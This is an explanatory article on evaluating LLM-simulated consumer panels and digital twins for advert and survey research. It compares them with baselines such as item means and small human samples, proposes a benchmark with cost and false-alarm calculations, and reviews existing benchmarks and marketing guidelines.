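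Improving a simulated panel's score on one test can worsen its score on another. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, their digital twins' answers became almost as varied as people's, an apparent improvement in distribution similarity. Ahn and colleagues found that the averages became less accurate. Their correlation with human averages across questions fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and the typical gap between simulated and human averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

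A simulated panel may match the average and spread of human answers but still get the shape of the distribution wrong. In the same 19 studies, differences in shape typically accounted for about a third of the squared distance between the simulated and human distributions, and a firm can't fix those differences by shifting or stretching the simulated answers. If it cares about the one customer in ten who would pay £90 for a kettle, it should check that group directly.

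All four measures can also miss how one answer relates to another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants households to charge their cars overnight. A simulated survey might get the average willingness right but confuse an interest in cheap electricity with having a charger at home. The supplier would then aim its offer at the wrong households. The paper's tests also treat perfect consistency as an error, because real people sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again.

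### What to compare a score with

Every score needs a simpler method to compare it with, and six comparisons cover most cases.

| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Random answers | How much of the score comes free |
| Item mean | Whether the panel knows anything about individuals |
| Model with no persona | Whether personas help at all |
| Demographic facts only | Whether a detailed twin is worth its cost |
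| Human forecasters | Whether the firm's own staff could have guessed the result |
| Small human sample | How many interviews the panel is worth |

The ceiling is test-retest reliability. A fair score measures how far the panel gets from the best simple baseline towards that ceiling:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{panel} - \text{baseline}}{\text{human consistency} - \text{baseline}}$$

In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the twins scored 72.65 and people repeating their own answers scored 81.63, so the twins reached 89 per cent of human consistency. But predicting the mean answer to each item scored 75.56, higher than the twins. On a scale where the item mean is 0 per cent and human consistency is 100 per cent, the twins scored −48 per cent. On the same kind of scale, Park and colleagues' newest twins reached 67 per cent.

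A panel that uses only demographic facts should also beat a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex and other demographic traits. Chen and colleagues built such a table from half of their survey data and tested it on the other half. On American attitudes it was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best of four language models tied with it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 per cent. On the World Values Survey the table was right 38.8 per cent of the time and the best model 27.7 per cent.

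Lookup tables and item means both require people's answers to the same question, which a firm won't have for a new advert. The most useful comparison in that case is with a small human sample. If a panel's predicted effects are typically off by *e* standard deviations, a test with 2/*e*² people per advert would be about as accurate. In Vivalt's economics experiments, the average squared error of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts was 0.0213, which matches a test with about 94 people per group. Predicting each experiment's effect from the average of the others was as accurate as a test with about 57 people per group. Both sample sizes are slightly too low, because the published effects contain errors of their own. Two groups of 94 would cost a company $269 on Prolific, so a forecast that accurate is worth roughly that much.

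### A benchmark for advert tests

A trade body or a group of universities could build a benchmark that tests panels on the decisions advertisers make. It might cover five product categories, such as kettles, soft drinks and insurance. For each category, the organisers would take a current advert and write 40 new ones after the training cut-off of every model they plan to test. Twenty would differ from the current advert in substance, and the rest would have only changes that shouldn't matter, such as "Takes £30 a year off your electricity bill" instead of "Cuts £30 a year off your electricity bill".

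The benchmark needs so many adverts without an effect because it has to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. In the marketing replications, by Yeykelis and colleagues' own coding, the simulation gave a false alarm for 16 of the 31 findings where people had shown no effect (52 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 33 and 70 per cent. If a panel raised ten false alarms in 100 such cases, the range would be 5 to 18 per cent.

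In the human study, each person could see one advert from every category. Four hundred people would see each new advert, and 2,500 would see the current advert in each category, because every comparison in that category depends on it. This would take 18,500 people and cost about $26,400 at the Prolific rate for companies. Each comparison would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The organisers could also check that the trivial changes really were trivial. Pooling the 20 in each category would let them estimate the average effect to within about 0.05 standard deviations.

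Anyone entering a panel would register in advance the model version, prompt, personas, number of calls and what counts as a win. They could adjust the set-up on older adverts, but not on the benchmark. For a win, a predicted effect above 0.1 human standard deviations would be a better rule than statistical significance, which an entrant could reach by making more model calls.

The benchmark should report results for groups such as older and younger buyers, but it would have too few people to test these group differences for each advert separately. With 400 people per advert, the effects on two equal age groups would have to differ by about 0.3 standard deviations to be detectable. The organisers could instead compare the predicted and actual age differences across all 100 adverts that differ in substance.

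They should also run perhaps 20 of the adverts as real online campaigns. Clicks are rare, so detecting a rise in the click rate from 2 to 2.5 per cent takes about 13,800 views per advert. At $10 per 1,000 views, the 20 adverts would cost about $2,800. Viewers would have to be assigned to adverts at random, because advertising platforms normally show each advert to the people most likely to respond to it.

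Asking 500 of the participants the same questions again two weeks later would cost about $700 and give the test-retest ceiling. When a new model comes out, rerunning a panel with 400 simulated participants for each of the 205 adverts would cost about $2,950 with Claude Fable 5.2. The organisers would need new adverts once the old ones and their results had been published, since later models might be trained on them.

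If a panel misjudges the current kettle advert, all 40 kettle comparisons go wrong together, so the 200 comparisons provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would. The organisers should report each category separately. Good results in all five would not guarantee a good result in another category, such as cars.

The kettle maker can't spend $26,400 on a benchmark, but it may have old A/B tests to check the panel against. It would need about 50 of them to tell a panel that is right 70 per cent of the time from a coin toss. Twenty would be too few, because a panel that picked the winner in 14 of them could have a true success rate anywhere between 46 and 88 per cent.

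### Setting the pass mark

How accurate the panel needs to be depends on what a wrong decision costs. If the firm switches to a headline that really is better, it gains some amount. If it switches to one that isn't, it loses the cost of the change and perhaps some sales. Following the panel pays off only if

$$\text{share of apparent winners that are real} > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{loss} + \text{gain}}.$$

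The table shows the corresponding limit on false alarms, again assuming that 20 of 100 headlines are better and that the panel finds 74 per cent of them.

| Loss from a wrong switch | Share of winners that must be real | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain from a right one | 33% | 37% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 18.5% |
| Four times the gain | 80% | 4.6% |

The 52 per cent rate in the marketing replications is too high for every row. It would be acceptable only if a wrong switch cost about a third of what a right one earned, as might be true of an email line that the firm can change the next day. A panel with ten false alarms in the benchmark's 100 cases would narrowly qualify for the middle row, since its true rate is probably below 18 per cent. To qualify for the bottom row, it would need to have no false alarms in the 100 cases, so a firm facing losses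 that large should keep testing on people.

With 400 people per headline, screening out 44 headlines saves the firm about $25,100 in testing but loses it four better headlines. Screening therefore pays if a better headline is worth less than about $6,300 to the firm.

Tigre and Souto propose fixed thresholds instead, in a sequence that starts with the cheapest check:

1. Compare the simulated customers' profiles with those of real customers. If matching the two leaves the panel with an effective size of less than 1 per cent of its original size, abandon it.
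2. Run the panel on several models and compare how they rank the customer segments. Abandon it if the correlation between any two rankings is below 0.5.
3. Survey some real customers and measure, in each segment, how much their answers rise when the simulated answers rise by one point. Abandon the panel for any segment where this slope is below 0.5 or above 1.5.

The first two checks can rule out a panel without any human answers, but human answers are needed before the panel can be trusted. Tigre and Souto also limit each verdict to one kind of question, one model version and prompt, one population and one period. These rules are sensible. However, the slope is a weak test on its own, because a panel that rated every kettle exactly one point too high would still have a perfect slope of 1.

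Slopes are also hard to measure in small samples. In Tigre and Souto's invented example, a company surveys 200 customers about a biodegradable cleaning product. The slope is 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44 and 0.48 for rural women over 55. The company may go on to correct the men's simulated answers but must discard the women's. If each of the three segments shown contained a third of the sample, and the simulated answers were about as good as those of typical digital twins, each slope would have a margin of error of around 0.4, too large for the company to tell the two slopes apart.

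The procedure allows a correction only if the firm has a record of everyone it invited to the survey, including those who didn't answer. If unhappy customers are less likely to reply, even this record isn't enough. In simulations where people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given, the corrected 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2 per cent of the time.

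### Existing benchmarks

Many of the same people took part in several of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, so researchers can test whether digital twins capture differences between individuals. But most of the studies weren't about adverts. Participants answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to take their estimate of human consistency from Twin-2K-500.

SocSci210 is much larger, with 210 social science experiments and more than 400,000 participants. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and kept 40 for testing. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's responses around the item mean these models could predict.

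| Model | Experiments used in training | Experiments kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Fine-tuned to prefer people's answers to others | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The fine-tuned models were better only on experiments they had been trained on. Anyone using SocSci210 as a benchmark therefore needs to know which experiments were in a model's training data, and this is difficult to find out now that the data is public. Psych-201, the collection that Binz and colleagues used, has more responses, but they come from laboratory tasks rather than shopping or advertising.

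A newer study closer to marketing, *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), tested whether models reproduce well-known effects of visual design on consumers. The models reliably detected visual features but often missed what they meant to people. Adding research evidence to the prompt corrected the main effects, though the answers still varied too little. This is a fairly easy test, because a model should be able to reproduce an effect described in its prompt, and textbook effects are probably in its training data anyway. The paper recommends calibrated panels for early screening.

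*What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) has the advantage of using real behaviour. It compared simulated users' decisions about whether to click on an online shop's adverts with Google Ads data and with methods that don't use a language model. The data covered five demographic segments, which is too few to test reliably whether a panel ranks segments correctly, because with five points even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be luck.

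The largest source of real reactions to messages may be the headline experiments that the media site Upworthy ran on its own readers. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites several uses of such data. Raw model answers recovered only 39 per cent of one effect in the Upworthy data, whereas simulated readers in another study overstated the effect of rewriting headlines, so a firm can't assume that simulated effects are always too large. A fine-tuned language model picked the winning headline 46.9 per cent of the time, but a simpler regression on the text's embeddings was almost as accurate, at 46.3 per cent. A classifier based on word counts also predicted reactions to posts better than simulated participants did. Any benchmark for messages should therefore include a simple text model of this kind for comparison.

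The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* covers the widest range of checks, with eleven tests, twenty sources of human data and nine models. Chidichimo and colleagues, who work for the company Artificial Societies, found that models often answered too consistently, used too little of the answer scale and distorted the links between personality traits. More detailed profiles made some models more accurate and others less so. They set no general pass mark, and argue that anyone claiming a panel is equivalent to people should say in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Their data comes mostly from national surveys, personality questionnaires and experiments, so an advertiser could use their tests but would need its own adverts.

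### Guidelines for market researchers

In their guidelines for marketing research, Sarstedt and colleagues recommend running several models, preferably with extra context such as company documents, and varying the wording, the order of the options and the amount of information about each person. The researcher then compares each simulated participant's answers across models and prompts, and compares the panel's average and spread with those of a human sample.

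The German edition, *Ihr nächster Befragter ist vielleicht kein Mensch* (2026), includes checklists for three stages of a project:

- **Pretests:** check questions for clarity, ambiguity and tone, and check whether images are easy to understand and appealing.
- **Main studies:** consider whether the training data is relevant to the question, look for biases caused by the prompt, and compare the results with human data.
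- **Reporting:** disclose the use of a model and its limits, the model version, the prompt variations and the results, and watch for stereotypes, copyright problems and breaches of data protection.

The only number in the guidelines is an example threshold of more than 95 per cent for how often a model should answer in the requested format. A panel that answered 3 to every question would pass that check. On the comparison with people, the guidelines say only that a closer match is better. They don't include an item-mean baseline, adverts that should have no effect, or a limit on false alarms, so a firm would have to add those itself.

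The reporting checklist is more useful to a firm that buys simulated research. The kettle maker could ask a vendor for the model version, every prompt variation and all the results, including those that didn't match people's answers. If the vendor reports 90 per cent accuracy, the firm could also ask how accurate the item mean was on the same questions.
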